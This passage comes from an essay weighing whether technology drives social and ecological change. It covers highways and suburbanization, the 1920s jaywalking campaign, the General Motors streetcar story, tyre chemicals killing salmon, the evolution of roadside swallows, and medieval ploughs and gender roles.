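Step 2 is the claim that roads spread people and places apart. Between 1950 and 1990, the combined population within the 1950 boundaries of America's large central cities fell by 17%, while the metropolitan areas around them grew by 72%. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, Baum-Snow (2007) estimated how much of the cities' decline was caused by highways.

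He studied 139 metropolitan areas and counted highway "rays", which link the central business district with the area outside the city. A highway that ends downtown counts as one ray, and one that passes through counts as two. Since governments might have built highways towards suburbs that were growing anyway, he also used the 1947 plan. Planners wanted to connect distant cities, and some places got more planned rays simply because they were near other large centres. The number of planned rays had no clear relation to how fast a metropolitan area had been growing, but it did predict how many rays governments later built.

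Baum-Snow found that each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9%, so a highway through the city, which counts as two rays, reduced it by about 18%. Without the interstate system, he calculated, the total population of central cities would have grown by about 8%. He also found that the planned rays did not predict population change from 1910 to 1950, before the highways existed, which makes it less likely that the planners had picked cities whose centres were already emptying.

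Baum-Snow estimates that highways explain about a third of the central cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers have pointed to crime, the desegregation of city schools, and white residents leaving as black residents arrived as causes. Baum-Snow also notes that suburbs were growing before the Second World War, and in other countries too.

How far people lived from work matters for the loop, as well as how many people left. *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (Baum-Snow, 2011) found that highways moved homes out of central cities more than they moved jobs. This fits Duranton and Turner's estimate that 10% more interstate made commutes about 1% longer.

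Baum-Snow's work also offers more support for step 1. Metropolitan areas that were growing quickly in the 1940s had more highway by 1990, even though the 1947 plan hadn't favoured them, because state and local governments added to the plan. Population growth isn't the same as growth in cars, but the pattern suggests that officials sometimes built roads in response to demand.

None of these three economists directly tested steps 3 and 4, in which walking and transit become less useful and more households have to buy a car. Both steps are plausible, and anyone who has tried to live without a car in an American suburb will probably believe them. But the measured evidence supports only parts of the loop and doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

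### The fight over the street

Americans had settled whether cars had any right to go fast in a city before engineers built the first urban highways. *Street Rivals*, by the historian Peter Norton (2007), follows that argument from about 1910 to 1930. It draws on social constructivism, the view that social groups, interests and interpretations decide what a technology becomes. Norton argues there, and in his book *Fighting Traffic*, that people had to change their idea of what a street was for before anyone could rebuild streets for cars.

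The old idea of the street was a serious obstacle to drivers. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Judges generally held that pedestrians could use the whole roadway, and juries tended to make the driver pay. People bought cars largely because they were faster than horses, but under the old idea, driving fast was a misuse of the street.

The driver was also dangerous. Traffic accidents killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio programme that interviewed Norton. Newspapers mostly blamed drivers. Safety parades had floats showing cars as demons, and grieving parents dedicated monuments to dead children.

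In Cincinnati in 1923, more than 42,000 people, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and other local motor interests organised against it. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, supporters bought quarter-page advertisements, while opponents bought full pages warning that the law would put a wall around the city and ruin its trade. Voters rejected the law, by seven to one according to a newspaper headline that Norton cites.

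Norton says this fright did the most to convince "motordom", as the car industry and its allies called themselves, that they would have to fight for the car's place in the city. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned in 1920 that bad publicity about accidents could lead to almost unbearable restrictions. His answer was to persuade people that streets were for vehicles, which made pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

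Motordom found the word "jaywalker" very useful. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was originally someone who didn't know how to walk in a city, who might only be getting in other pedestrians' way. Motordom promoted a new meaning, a person who crossed the street in the wrong place. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, safety campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of a crowd. In a New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

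The campaign also reached the newspapers. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, sent reporters blank forms for describing accidents. It then drew its own conclusions about who was at fault and sent the statistics back for publication. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before the first forms came in that pedestrians were to blame for most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic judge was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents.

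Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. A traffic commission led by a Studebaker salesman and dominated by motor interests hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to write an ordinance. From January 1925, the ordinance required pedestrians to cross downtown streets at crosswalks and set fines for jaywalkers. Because people had ignored earlier rules, the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement and ran frequent radio talks about the new ones. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. The ordinance became a model for cities across the country.

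Norton gives good evidence of intent. He quotes people saying what they wanted before they got it, and he traces who paid for the signs, the advertisements and the statistics. It is harder to show that the campaign caused the change. Motordom didn't invent the word "jaywalking" or the offence. Kansas City was already arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page on a history website. When the city's police tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

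Norton's own evidence also suggests that cars could frighten people off the street without any campaign. Parents taught their children to look both ways, and pedestrians in Los Angeles rarely used their legal right to stop cars at crossings because they didn't believe the cars would stop. As fewer people walked in the road, it became easier to drive fast, which frightened away more pedestrians. The campaign made staying out of the road look like good manners and later got it written into law, but some people would probably have stopped walking there anyway.

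### Roads, zones and parking spaces

Governments also made decisions that accounts of the loop tend to leave out. In 1944 Congress told the federal roads commissioner to plan a national highway system. The system's stated aims were to connect the main cities and industrial centres by direct routes, serve national defence, and link up with important roads in Canada and Mexico. Baum-Snow points out that the act does not mention local commuting. The commissioner approved 37,324 miles of routes in 1947, but most of them had to wait for money. In 1956 Congress enlarged the system to 41,000 miles, including some roads meant mainly for commuters, and committed the federal government to paying 90% of the construction cost.

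That share made it sensible for states to build highways with much smaller benefits. A state that paid the whole cost of a $100 million highway would want at least $100 million of benefit from it, but a state that paid only $10 million could justify building it for far less. In Baum-Snow's 139 metropolitan areas, the interstate system grew from 161 miles in 1950 to 16,716 in 1990. Because federal money covered most of the cost under an act of Congress, it is hard to attribute this growth to the technology alone.

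City and suburban councils made smaller decisions that also favoured the car. Zoning laws divide a town into districts and limit what people may build in each. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law in Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, that kept shops and apartment buildings out of certain residential districts. Homeowners often wanted such laws to protect quiet streets and property values, and some wanted to keep out poorer neighbours. But banning shops from a large residential district also puts them beyond a short walk for many residents.

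Minimum parking rules are more directly connected with cars. Columbus, Ohio, began requiring parking for apartment buildings in 1923, and most American cities adopted similar rules after the Second World War. Suppose a council requires four spaces for every 1,000 square feet of shop. Each space takes about 300 square feet, including room to manoeuvre, so the car park covers more ground than a one-storey shop. The owner must provide it even if most customers would have walked, and it makes their walk longer. Councils usually voted for these rules because parked cars were already crowding the streets, so the rules are one of the clearest examples of step 1, although the feedback depended on those votes.

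### Did General Motors destroy the streetcars?

According to a popular story, General Motors bought up America's streetcars to scrap them and sell cars. The story became famous in 1974, when the lawyer Bradford Snell presented a version of it to a Senate subcommittee. It has some basis in a criminal case. In 1949 a jury convicted General Motors, Firestone, Standard Oil of California, Phillips Petroleum, Mack and others of conspiracy. They had put money into National City Lines and a related company, which bought local transit systems and often replaced their streetcars with buses.

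Judge Lindley's appeal court opinion in *United States v. National City Lines* (1951) sets out two charges against the companies, neither of which was conspiring to destroy the streetcars. The jury acquitted them of conspiring to gain control of transit firms in many cities and to shut out competing suppliers. It convicted them of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses, fuel, tyres and tubes to the transit firms that National City Lines and its partners controlled.

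The evidence was still fairly damning. The suppliers had paid over nine million dollars, more than the market price, for stock in the transit companies, and received ten-year contracts that excluded their rivals. The contracts also barred the transit companies from buying new equipment that did not run on gas, which ruled out electric streetcars and trolleybuses. But Lindley wrote that National City Lines had thought of the scheme and approached the suppliers for money, and that it was looking for cities where streetcars were "no longer practicable". By the 1947 indictment, the transit companies controlled 46 systems in 45 cities.

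Most historians who have examined the story now reject it as the main explanation for the streetcars' decline. Many streetcar companies were in financial trouble by the end of the First World War, well before National City Lines existed. City governments often held down the companies' fares while costs rose, and made them pay for paving the street around their tracks. Cars took some of the streetcars' passengers and blocked the tracks, which slowed service for the rest. Streetcars also disappeared from many cities where National City Lines owned nothing.

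Historians disagree about which explanation should replace the conspiracy. According to Norton, Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose the car over mass transit, whereas Clay McShane emphasised an alliance between motor groups and city planners who wanted to rebuild cities for cars. Fares, paving duties and traffic rules also helped decide whether the car or the streetcar was fitter. Some writers leave these out and treat the result as a kind of Darwinian selection, in which the fitter car drove the streetcar to extinction. General Motors and its partners profited from the streetcars' decline and probably hastened it in some places, but the streetcar industry was already failing.

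### What people wanted and what they got

People clearly set out to turn city streets over to cars. Hayes, Graham and the Los Angeles automobile club wanted pedestrians out of the way, and they largely succeeded. Congress wanted fast roads between cities and got them. According to McShane, leading planners hoped to spread out the urban population, so some of the dispersal was deliberate too. Saying the car did any of this would hide the role of the people who worked for it.

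People in the 1920s foresaw road deaths and accepted them, as people do today. The Los Angeles club campaigned for pedestrian tunnels near schools. Voters in Cincinnati knew that fast cars killed people but rejected a proposal to limit cars' speed with governors. They may have thought the governors wouldn't work, or believed the warnings about lost trade.

The emptying of the central cities is closer to an effect that nobody wanted, at least on the scale at which it happened. Many engineers and officials expected highways to relieve congestion and revive downtowns, and the suburban planners who wanted dispersal hardly needed the old centres to decline. The return of congestion is a clearer case, since it benefited nobody and defeated the usual argument for building the road. But it soon became foreseeable. The economist Anthony Downs described the effect in 1962, before governments had built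 most of the urban interstates, and they built them anyway.

Car dependence is the hardest to classify. Car makers wanted every household to buy a car, but none of the campaigns that Norton describes aimed to move grocery stores out of walking distance. That change resulted from decisions by many grocers, homeowners, councils and highway departments, each responding to what the others had already done. The self-reinforcing explanation is strongest in this case, although the measurements are also the most limited.

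The two explanations are compatible because some of the feedback was political. Every new driver was a potential motor club member and voter against speed governors. E. B. Lefferts of the Los Angeles club admitted that it was not particularly difficult to sell pedestrian control to people who were already "motor-minded". As cars spread, the lobby grew stronger, and its victories made owning a car more worthwhile. But a petition in Cincinnati frightened motordom's leaders in 1923, so they evidently didn't think the outcome was inevitable.

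The claim that the car acted like a force of its own is partly right about its spread, though that force was the combined effect of many people's decisions and not something in the car. The claim is wrong if it means that the car was pursuing a goal. The organized car interests known as motordom were pursuing one, and when pedestrians ignored their painted crossings and warning signs, they tried ridicule, radio talks, newspaper statistics and lessons for schoolchildren instead.

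## What have cars and roads done to other species?

Hardly anyone has bought a car or built a road in order to change other species, so most of the effects on them are unintended. Biologists call the study of these effects road ecology. Roads divide habitat, vehicles hit animals, tyres and engines produce poisons and noise, and a few species do well on verges or under bridges.

### Land cut into pieces

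*A global map of roadless areas and their conservation status* (Ibisch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) mapped all land at least a kilometre from any road. Excluding Greenland and Antarctica, about 80% of the world's land qualified, but it was divided into about 600,000 patches. More than half of these were smaller than one square kilometre, and only 7% were larger than 100 square kilometres.

The roadless share depends heavily on the one-kilometre cutoff, which Ibisch and colleagues chose after reviewing the literature on how far the effects of roads reach. Every effect they found appeared within a kilometre of the road, but 39% extended to two kilometres and 14% to five. With a five-kilometre cutoff, the roadless share falls to 57%.

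The map also misses roads, because it relies on OpenStreetMap, which volunteers draw. In her doctoral thesis, Hoffmann checked a random sample of supposedly roadless areas in boreal Canada and Central Europe against satellite images. Adding the missing roads reduced the roadless land by 27% in the Canadian sample and 28% in the European one. All of the sampled areas in Central Europe contained roads.

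A map like this can't show that roads do harm, since deserts have few roads and few species for much the same reason. Comparing land near roads with land far from them gives better evidence. Hoffmann cites research that found reduced mammal populations up to five kilometres from roads and reduced bird populations up to one kilometre away. She also reports that 95% of deforestation in the Amazon happens within 5.5 kilometres of a road.

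Loggers and farmers use roads to reach and clear forest, and then they want more roads, a process that Ibisch and colleagues call "contagious development". It resembles the feedback between roads and suburbs, and is the best example of self-reinforcing spread in road ecology. But governments and logging firms often build roads towards land they already plan to clear, so the process doesn't always start with a road.

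### Deaths on the road

Nobody knows how many animals cars kill. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* (2017) repeats an estimate of perhaps 365 million a year in the United States. That is exactly a million a day, so it looks like a round guess. The paper also gives more than 57 million birds a year for Europe, while *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals* (Grilo and colleagues, 2020) estimates 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year there. Researchers get such totals by scaling up counts from a limited number of roads, where scavengers remove many of the bodies before anyone counts them.

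Even an accurate count of roadkill wouldn't show which species are in trouble. A common bird species can lose millions every year and remain common, while a few dozen deaths may seriously harm a rare cat species.

Some of these deaths are also intentional. *Road ecology of a Chihuahuan Desert snake community* (2025) cites studies in which drivers hit snakes more often than other objects on the road. Among 16 dead western diamondback rattlesnakes with an identifiable point of impact, a wheel had struck 56% in the middle of the body. This is consistent with drivers aiming at them, but the middle makes up most of a snake's body, so accidental hits would often land there too.

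### Tyre dust and traffic noise

In the 1990s, biologists in the Pacific Northwest began to document adult coho salmon in urban creeks that people had restored for wildlife dying after rainstorms before they could spawn. In the worst creeks, more than 90% can die every year, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* (2026).

The deaths were correlated with traffic, so researchers suspected something that washed off the roads. *Treading Water*, by McIntyre and colleagues, found that water in which particles of tyre tread had been soaked caused the same symptoms in coho and killed them. It didn't affect chum salmon, a close relative.

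*A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian et al., 2021) then identified the poison as 6PPD-quinone. Tyre makers add a chemical called 6PPD, which reacts with ozone before the ozone can crack the rubber. The reaction produces 6PPD-quinone, which rain washes off the road in particles of worn tyre. Tian and colleagues calculated that 0.8 micrograms per litre would kill half the coho exposed, and they found up to 19 micrograms per litre in road runoff and creeks.

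*Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* describes how researchers later cut their estimate of the lethal concentration to 0.095 micrograms per litre, about an eighth of the first estimate, after a commercial reference sample became available and measurement methods improved. The chemical is therefore more toxic than it first appeared. But the early creek measurements were presumably too high for the same reason, so it would be misleading to compare the old creek figure of 19 micrograms per litre with the new lethal concentration.

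Tyre makers seem to have been unaware of this danger, whereas anyone could have predicted the noise of cities. They have used 6PPD since the 1960s, and The Daily World's *Every tire produces a chemical that kills coho salmon* (2026) says it extended a tyre's life from at most 10,000 miles to at least 60,000, although radial construction probably accounts for some of that gain. To discover the danger, a firm would have had to test a substance that it never put in the tyre, and test it on the right fish. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026), a review of seven decades of research, notes that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use in toxicity tests, are at least a hundred times less sensitive than coho.

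Tyre makers have known about the chemical's effect on salmon since 2021. In January 2026 a federal court in San Francisco began hearing a case that fishermen's groups had brought against 13 of them under the Endangered Species Act. The Straits Times' *Tyre companies face US trial on additive said to kill salmon* reports the researcher Edward Kolodziej's testimony that one car's four tyres could produce enough of the chemical to kill more than 11 million salmon. Tiffany Thomas, a consultant, testified in response that concentrations in waterways were well below lethal doses and that the plaintiffs' findings came from laboratory conditions. Her objection is a good reason to doubt the 11 million figure, which would require all of the chemical to reach fish, but a weaker reason to doubt the deaths themselves, since biologists first saw those in creeks and only later reproduced them in tanks.

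The effect of noise is harder to isolate, because a noisy road also brings fumes, lights and collisions. In *An experimental investigation into the effects of traffic noise on distributions of birds*, McClure and colleagues (2013) played traffic noise through half a kilometre of loudspeakers at a roadless site in Idaho where migrating birds stop in autumn. They played the noise for some days and not for others. When it was on, they counted over a quarter fewer birds, and some species avoided the area almost completely.

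### Homes on verges and under bridges

Some species benefit from roads. *Road verges support pollinators in agricultural landscapes* (Phillips et al., 2019) found more flowers and pollinating insects along verges and hedges in south-west England than in the middle of fields. But there were fewer insects right beside the road, and summer mowing also reduced their numbers. Verges probably compare well with modern fields partly because those fields provide so little for insects.

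Cliff swallows have done especially well. They build mud nests on vertical walls beneath an overhang, which highway bridges provide. *Where Has All the Road Kill Gone?* (Brown and Brown, 2013) reports that the swallows of south-western Nebraska now nest mainly on bridges, overpasses and culverts, close to traffic, in colonies that average 404 nests and can reach 6,000. The birds began to use roadside sites often in the early to mid-1980s, probably because more bridges and culverts were being built.

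### Did the swallows evolve?

Brown and Brown had studied these colonies since 1982, and they stopped for every dead swallow they saw as they drove between colonies. They kept the bodies in good enough condition to preserve, between 2 and 20 a year. Over 30 years the number fell, from about 20 a year to about 4 according to Mayer (2013) in *Natural selection in real time via road kill*. Meanwhile the swallow population grew.

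They then compared the wings of 104 adults killed on roads with those of 134 that had died by accident in the researchers' nets. The road-killed birds had longer wings, and the gap widened over the years as wings in the general population became shorter. Swallows often sit on the road, and a bird with shorter wings can take off more steeply. So perhaps cars killed the long-winged birds and left the short-winged ones to breed.

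Brown and Brown ruled out several other explanations. They had driven about the same distance each year, along the same roads. The birds that might have eaten the carcasses hadn't become more common. Traffic hadn't fallen either, as far as they could tell from visitor numbers at the local lake.

Other explanations remain. Swallows may learn to avoid cars after a near miss or by watching other birds. If swallows learned mainly from near misses, young birds should die more often than older ones, and they didn't, but this is weak evidence against learning from others. Cars may also have killed off the boldest birds, regardless of wing length. The wings may also have shortened for reasons unrelated to traffic, such as severe weather or a change in the insects the swallows eat. Scientific American's *Swallows May Be Evolving to Dodge Traffic* quotes Charles Brown saying that he doesn't attribute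 everything to wing length.

A rough calculation from Brown and Brown's figures also counts against cars as the main cause. They recorded 2,318 colonies over about 30 years, or roughly 77 a year, and at 404 nests each that makes about 31,000 nests and 62,000 adults. The preserved bodies were 15–20% of the carcasses they found, at least in 2009–2011, so even a year with 20 preserved birds implies only 100 to 130 carcasses, or about 0.2% of the adults. They must have missed many, and deaths may have been concentrated in a few colonies. But even if they missed nine out of ten, cars killed only about 2% of the adults each year, so any natural selection by cars would be weak. Learning seems at least as likely an explanation for the fall in deaths.

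The study also has no direct evidence that the change was genetic. Experiments on amphibians can provide better evidence, because researchers can move eggs between ponds. In *Road to evolution?* (2012), the ecologist Steven Brady swapped spotted salamander eggs in Connecticut between roadside pools, which receive salty runoff, and woodland pools. Young salamanders from both groups did worse in roadside pools, but those from roadside parents survived there better than those from woodland parents, as one would expect if the roadside populations had adapted.

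Brady then ran similar experiments with wood frogs, which breed in the same kinds of pool, and got the opposite result. In *Microgeographic maladaptive performance and deme depression in response to roads and runoff* (2013), he reported that tadpoles from roadside populations survived less well and had more deformities. Mothers living beside roads may pass on damage through their eggs, in which case the frogs' decline needn't be genetic. Either way, a species doesn't necessarily adapt to a road after living beside it for generations.

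*Road Mortality Contributes to the Evolution of an Urban–Rural Cline* (2025) argues that traffic helps explain why the coat colour of eastern grey squirrels changes from city to countryside.

### Who built the niche?

Road builders and drivers clearly alter the environment. For this to be niche construction that affects evolution, it must also change selection on other species, and those species must evolve in response. There is some evidence of changed selection for both the swallows and the salamanders, but the evidence that they evolved in response is doubtful for the swallows and fairly convincing for the salamanders. Selection on coho could be extremely strong if some fish tolerate the chemical better than others, but so many adults die that the worst-affected populations may disappear within a century.

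Only organisms can construct niches, so a car cannot be a constructor, but people can, even when they build a niche by accident. *Molding the Planet* (Ertsen, Mauch and Russell, 2016) gives the example of pigeons, which benefit from shops that nobody built for them.

Which people count as the constructor depends on the effect. A highway department that builds a culvert creates a nesting site for swallows even if no car ever crosses it. Road builders and drivers both contribute to the death of a swallow hit by a car, and tyre companies also contribute when chemicals from tyres kill salmon. For most of these effects, the constructor is the road builders and drivers together, with the car as their equipment.

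Hardly any of these changes help cars to spread. Swallows living under a bridge don't increase car sales, and salmon deaths lead to lawsuits. The harm to wildlife is good evidence that cars and roads have unintended effects, but almost no evidence that they reinforce their own spread, except where roads open up forests.

### How much can people undo?

Road deaths of large animals are fairly easy to reduce, but doing so is expensive. *How Effective Is Road Mitigation at Reducing Road-Kill?* (Rytwinski et al., 2016) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that fences together with wildlife crossings (bridges or tunnels for animals) reduced deaths of large mammals by 83%. Roadside reflectors, which are much cheaper, reduced them by 1%. Crossings without fences had no detectable effect on road deaths, presumably because most animals kept walking across the road. Crossings do reconnect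 the land on either side, but they don't reduce noise or tyre dust.

Tyre dust spreads too widely for fences or tunnels to stop it. In 2022 Washington State authorised $500 million over 16 years to improve stormwater treatment, but rain runs off every road and car park in the state. The chemical, 6PPD, also travels in old tyres, which firms grind up to cushion artificial sports pitches. In *Tire dust killing salmon; state must bar chemical’s use*, Kenefick (2026) therefore argues for removing 6PPD from tyres altogether. He points out that opponents also called Washington's limits on copper in brake pads unworkable, but that the limits took effect smoothly and became a national model. Although Kenefick is campaigning for a ban, the copper limits are a good precedent.

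Tyres still need protection from ozone, however, and whatever replaces 6PPD could also be poisonous. *Synthesis and Toxicity Evaluation of Tire Rubber-Derived Quinones* (2023), a preprint, found that six close relatives of 6PPD-quinone had no toxic effect on rainbow trout, which 6PPD-quinone kills. But *Acute Toxicities of Three Para-Phenylenediamine Quinones to Coho Salmon* (2025) cites tests on trout cells suggesting that another relative, 7PPD-quinone, is about as toxic as 6PPD-quinone. According to Kenefick, the largest American producer of tyre additives announced a viable alternative in November 2025, while tyre makers and their lobbyists say alternatives need more testing.

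The bills Kenefick supports would ban the sale of new tyres containing 6PPD in Washington by 2035, 14 years after Tian and colleagues identified the poison. Tyres sold just before the deadline would go on shedding it until they wore out.

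## Do the older historical examples hold up?

Biologists can play traffic noise to birds or expose salmon to tyre particles and measure the effects, but no experiment can show how the Middle Ages would have gone without the stirrup. People who believe that technology remakes society still take many of their best-known examples from history. Four of these are medieval riding and farming equipment, the plough's effect on women's work, snowmobiles in Lapland, and some low bridges near New York. In each case, whether the technology caused the change is a separate question from whether anyone intended it.

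### The stirrup and the heavy plough

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped create feudalism, in which nobles held land in return for military service. A rider without stirrups who hits an enemy with a lance at full gallop risks falling off. With stirrups and a good saddle, he can hold the lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. White believed that stirrups reached the Franks in the early eighth century and that their ruler, Charles Martel, saw this advantage. In White's account, warhorses and armour were expensive, so Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who would serve him on horseback, and these horsemen became the feudal nobility.

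The story appeals partly because such a small object has such a large result. John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, retells it as settled history in a popular broadcast, saying that fiefdoms, knights in armour and horse-driven agriculture "all rode in on this little invention".

Most specialists are much less convinced. In a 1963 review, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough", the historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused White of giving simple causes for complex developments. There was little evidence for when stirrups arrived, and owning stirrups doesn't prove that riders fought in a new way. Bernard Bachrach later argued that Martel's armies made little use of stirrups. If he is right, Martel can't have given away land to exploit them.

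White qualified his determinism. He wrote that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to go through it, and noted that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. An essay on MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) suggests that his book may be the subtlest argument anyone has made for technological determinism. But White's qualification weakens his thesis. If two peoples had the same stirrups and only one built its society around mounted knights, other differences between them must explain most of the outcome.

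The stirrup probably didn't cause feudalism, though it may have made later cavalry more effective. Even in White's account, Martel deliberately created a cavalry, so only the social order that outlived him by centuries would count as unintended.

White's argument about the heavy plough has lasted better. Farmers around the Mediterranean used a light scratch plough, or ard, which breaks up the surface of dry soil but doesn't work in wet clay. The heavy plough has a coulter that cuts the soil vertically, a share that cuts it horizontally, and a curved mouldboard that turns it over. This buries the weeds and builds up ridges separated by furrows, which drain the field. White argued that the heavy plough opened the fertile clay of northern Europe to farming, and that the extra food let the population and towns grow.

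Hilton objected that White might have cause and effect backwards, since a growing population could have pushed peasants onto the clay and made them adopt a better plough. *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013) tests White's claim using the location of clay soils. This partly avoids the problem, because the soils formed long before the Middle Ages and so can't be a result of medieval population growth.

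They compared 268 European regions from the year 500 to 1300. In simplified form, their equation was

$$y_{it} = \beta\,(P_i \times D_t) + \text{controls} + a_i + c_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of cities per square kilometre in region $i$ and century $t$. $P_i$ is the share of the region's land with fertile clay, and $D_t$ is 0 before the year 1000 and 1 from then on, because most historians date the heavy plough's wide adoption to about that time. $a_i$ allows for permanent differences between regions, $c_t$ for changes that affected all of Europe, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything else. Suppose a clay region and a sandy region each have two cities in 900, and by 1300 the clay region has five and the sandy one four. Subtracting the sandy region's gain of two from the clay region's gain of three leaves one city as the estimated effect of the plough.

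Between 900 and 1300, the number of cities rose from about 20.5 to 32.1 per 100,000 square kilometres. Andersen and colleagues estimated that it would have reached only 30.5 without the heavy plough. By their estimates, the plough accounts for about 14% of the increase in cities and about 8% of the increase in population density. When they dropped the assumption about the year 1000 and estimated each century separately, the effect was generally close to zero in the early centuries and grew from about 900 onwards. They also repeated the analysis with land suitable for potatoes, which nobody in medieval Europe grew, and found no significant effect. If potato land had shown a similar effect, the plough results would probably have reflected some general advantage of good farmland.

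The test still has weaknesses. It uses soil type as a stand-in for the heavy plough because no records show how many farmers in each region had adopted it, so any other change that favoured clay after 1000 could produce the same pattern. The population figures are partly guesswork, and the population result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when the calculation allows for similarities between neighbouring regions. A separate analysis of 25 Danish counties attributed 71% of town growth to the heavy plough. Denmark has a lot of clay and the Danish data include smaller towns, which may explain part of the gap between 14% and 71%, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either number as precise.

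The heavy plough probably caused some of northern Europe's growth, though much less than a reader of White might expect. Peasants adopted it to get better harvests, and presumably hardly any of them were trying to found cities.

### Ploughs and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough also affected what people believe about women. Farming with hoes and sticks takes many people, and women do much of the work. Pulling a plough, or controlling the ox that pulls it, takes a lot of upper-body strength. It is also hard to do while looking after small children, whereas someone using a hoe can stop at any moment. Men therefore took over the fields in plough societies, and people came to believe that a woman's natural place was at home. Boserup thought this belief could outlast the farming that produced it.

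Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of pre-industrial societies. It has data on plough use for 1,156 societies, 159 of which used the plough. They matched these societies to the languages people speak today and to maps of where their speakers live, to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors used the plough.

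They then compared countries, allowing for income, climate, farmland and several features of the ancestral societies. In a country where everyone has plough-using ancestors, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower than in a similar country where nobody does. The average across all countries was 51%. Women in plough countries also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament. The plough accounted for only about 6% of the total variation in women's labour force participation.

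The estimates are smaller within countries. In surveys that recorded each person's district but not their ethnic group, the difference in women's employment almost disappeared, although people in plough districts still held less equal views about jobs and political leadership. In censuses from eight countries, which did record ethnicity, women from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. Some of the 12-point gap between countries may therefore come from other national differences. But women in the same district live under the same laws, so this comparison leaves out any effect the plough had through legislation.

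In Mongolia, ancestral plough use made no clear difference, perhaps because even the groups that had ploughs lived mainly off their animals. It made no clear difference in the Philippines either, and Alesina and colleagues don't know why.

The hardest problem is ruling out other causes. Societies that already wanted women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To get round this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps wheat, barley and rye, which need a lot of land prepared quickly, more than it helps sorghum and millet. Attitudes to women can't have changed which of these crops would grow in a place, and land suited to the first group does predict both plough use and less equal gender roles today. But the method works only if the land affected gender roles solely through the plough. Wheat country may also differ from millet country in its trade, wars and religions.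 The economists controlled for many such differences, but they couldn't account for all of them.

Religion is an example of how hard it is to choose the controls. Adding it lowered the 12-point estimate to about 10. If religion is a separate cause of inequality, the lower figure is better. Boserup, however, thought that plough farming had encouraged the veiling and seclusion of women. If she was right, religious custom is one of the ways the plough had its effect, and controlling for religion leaves part of that effect out of the estimate.

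Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grow up under the same laws and in the same job market but with different family backgrounds. Those with plough-using ancestors held less equal views about gender roles, and the women among them worked less outside the home. Parents seem to pass these beliefs on to their children. Cigno (2020), in *A Strictly Economic Explanation of Gender Norms*, argues instead that the descendants of ancient farmers may gain by marrying one another, and so keep up the old division of labour even after they emigrate to a modern economy.

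Later checks mostly support the comparison between countries. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) found that ancestral plough use had no significant effect on men's participation in the labour force, so it doesn't seem to reduce employment in general. The evidence from immigrants' children was less robust, because the estimates became much less precise when Vu allowed the effect of ancestral plough use to depend on how stable the ancestral climate had been.

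Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so data on 165 countries contain much less independent evidence than data on 165 unrelated countries would. Conley and Kelly (2024) warn in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many studies linking the distant past to the present may have found unusually strong results because of this. Vu allowed for the similarity between neighbours and still found the link with the plough.

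On balance, the plough probably contributed to unequal gender roles, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also one of the best historical examples of an unintended effect. Some early farmers may have been glad to see women leave the fields, but they could not have intended to keep women out of parliaments thousands of years later. The effect also did not constrain later generations very much. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labour force participation rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change in twenty years than the whole estimated gap between plough and non-plough countries.

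### Snowmobiles among the Skolts

Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi has an advantage over the other cases because he knew the community before snowmobiles arrived. He did fieldwork around Sevettijärvi in the late 1950s and returned after the first snowmobile had reached the area in the early 1960s. His book *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973) therefore draws on firsthand observation of both periods.

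Snowmobiles cut a shopping trip from three days by reindeer sled to about five hours, according to Everett Rogers's summary of the case in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*. By 1971 almost every household had a snowmobile. But the average household's herd had fallen from about 52 reindeer to about 12, and roughly two-thirds of households had given up herding.

Debt was part of the reason. A sled reindeer ate lichen and required no cash, but a snowmobile cost around $1,000, plus several hundred dollars a year for petrol and repairs. Families with few animals and little paid work had to borrow money or sell reindeer to keep a machine running, and each sale left them with a smaller herd to pay for the next repair. Families with large herds could afford the expense, so the gap between rich and poor widened.

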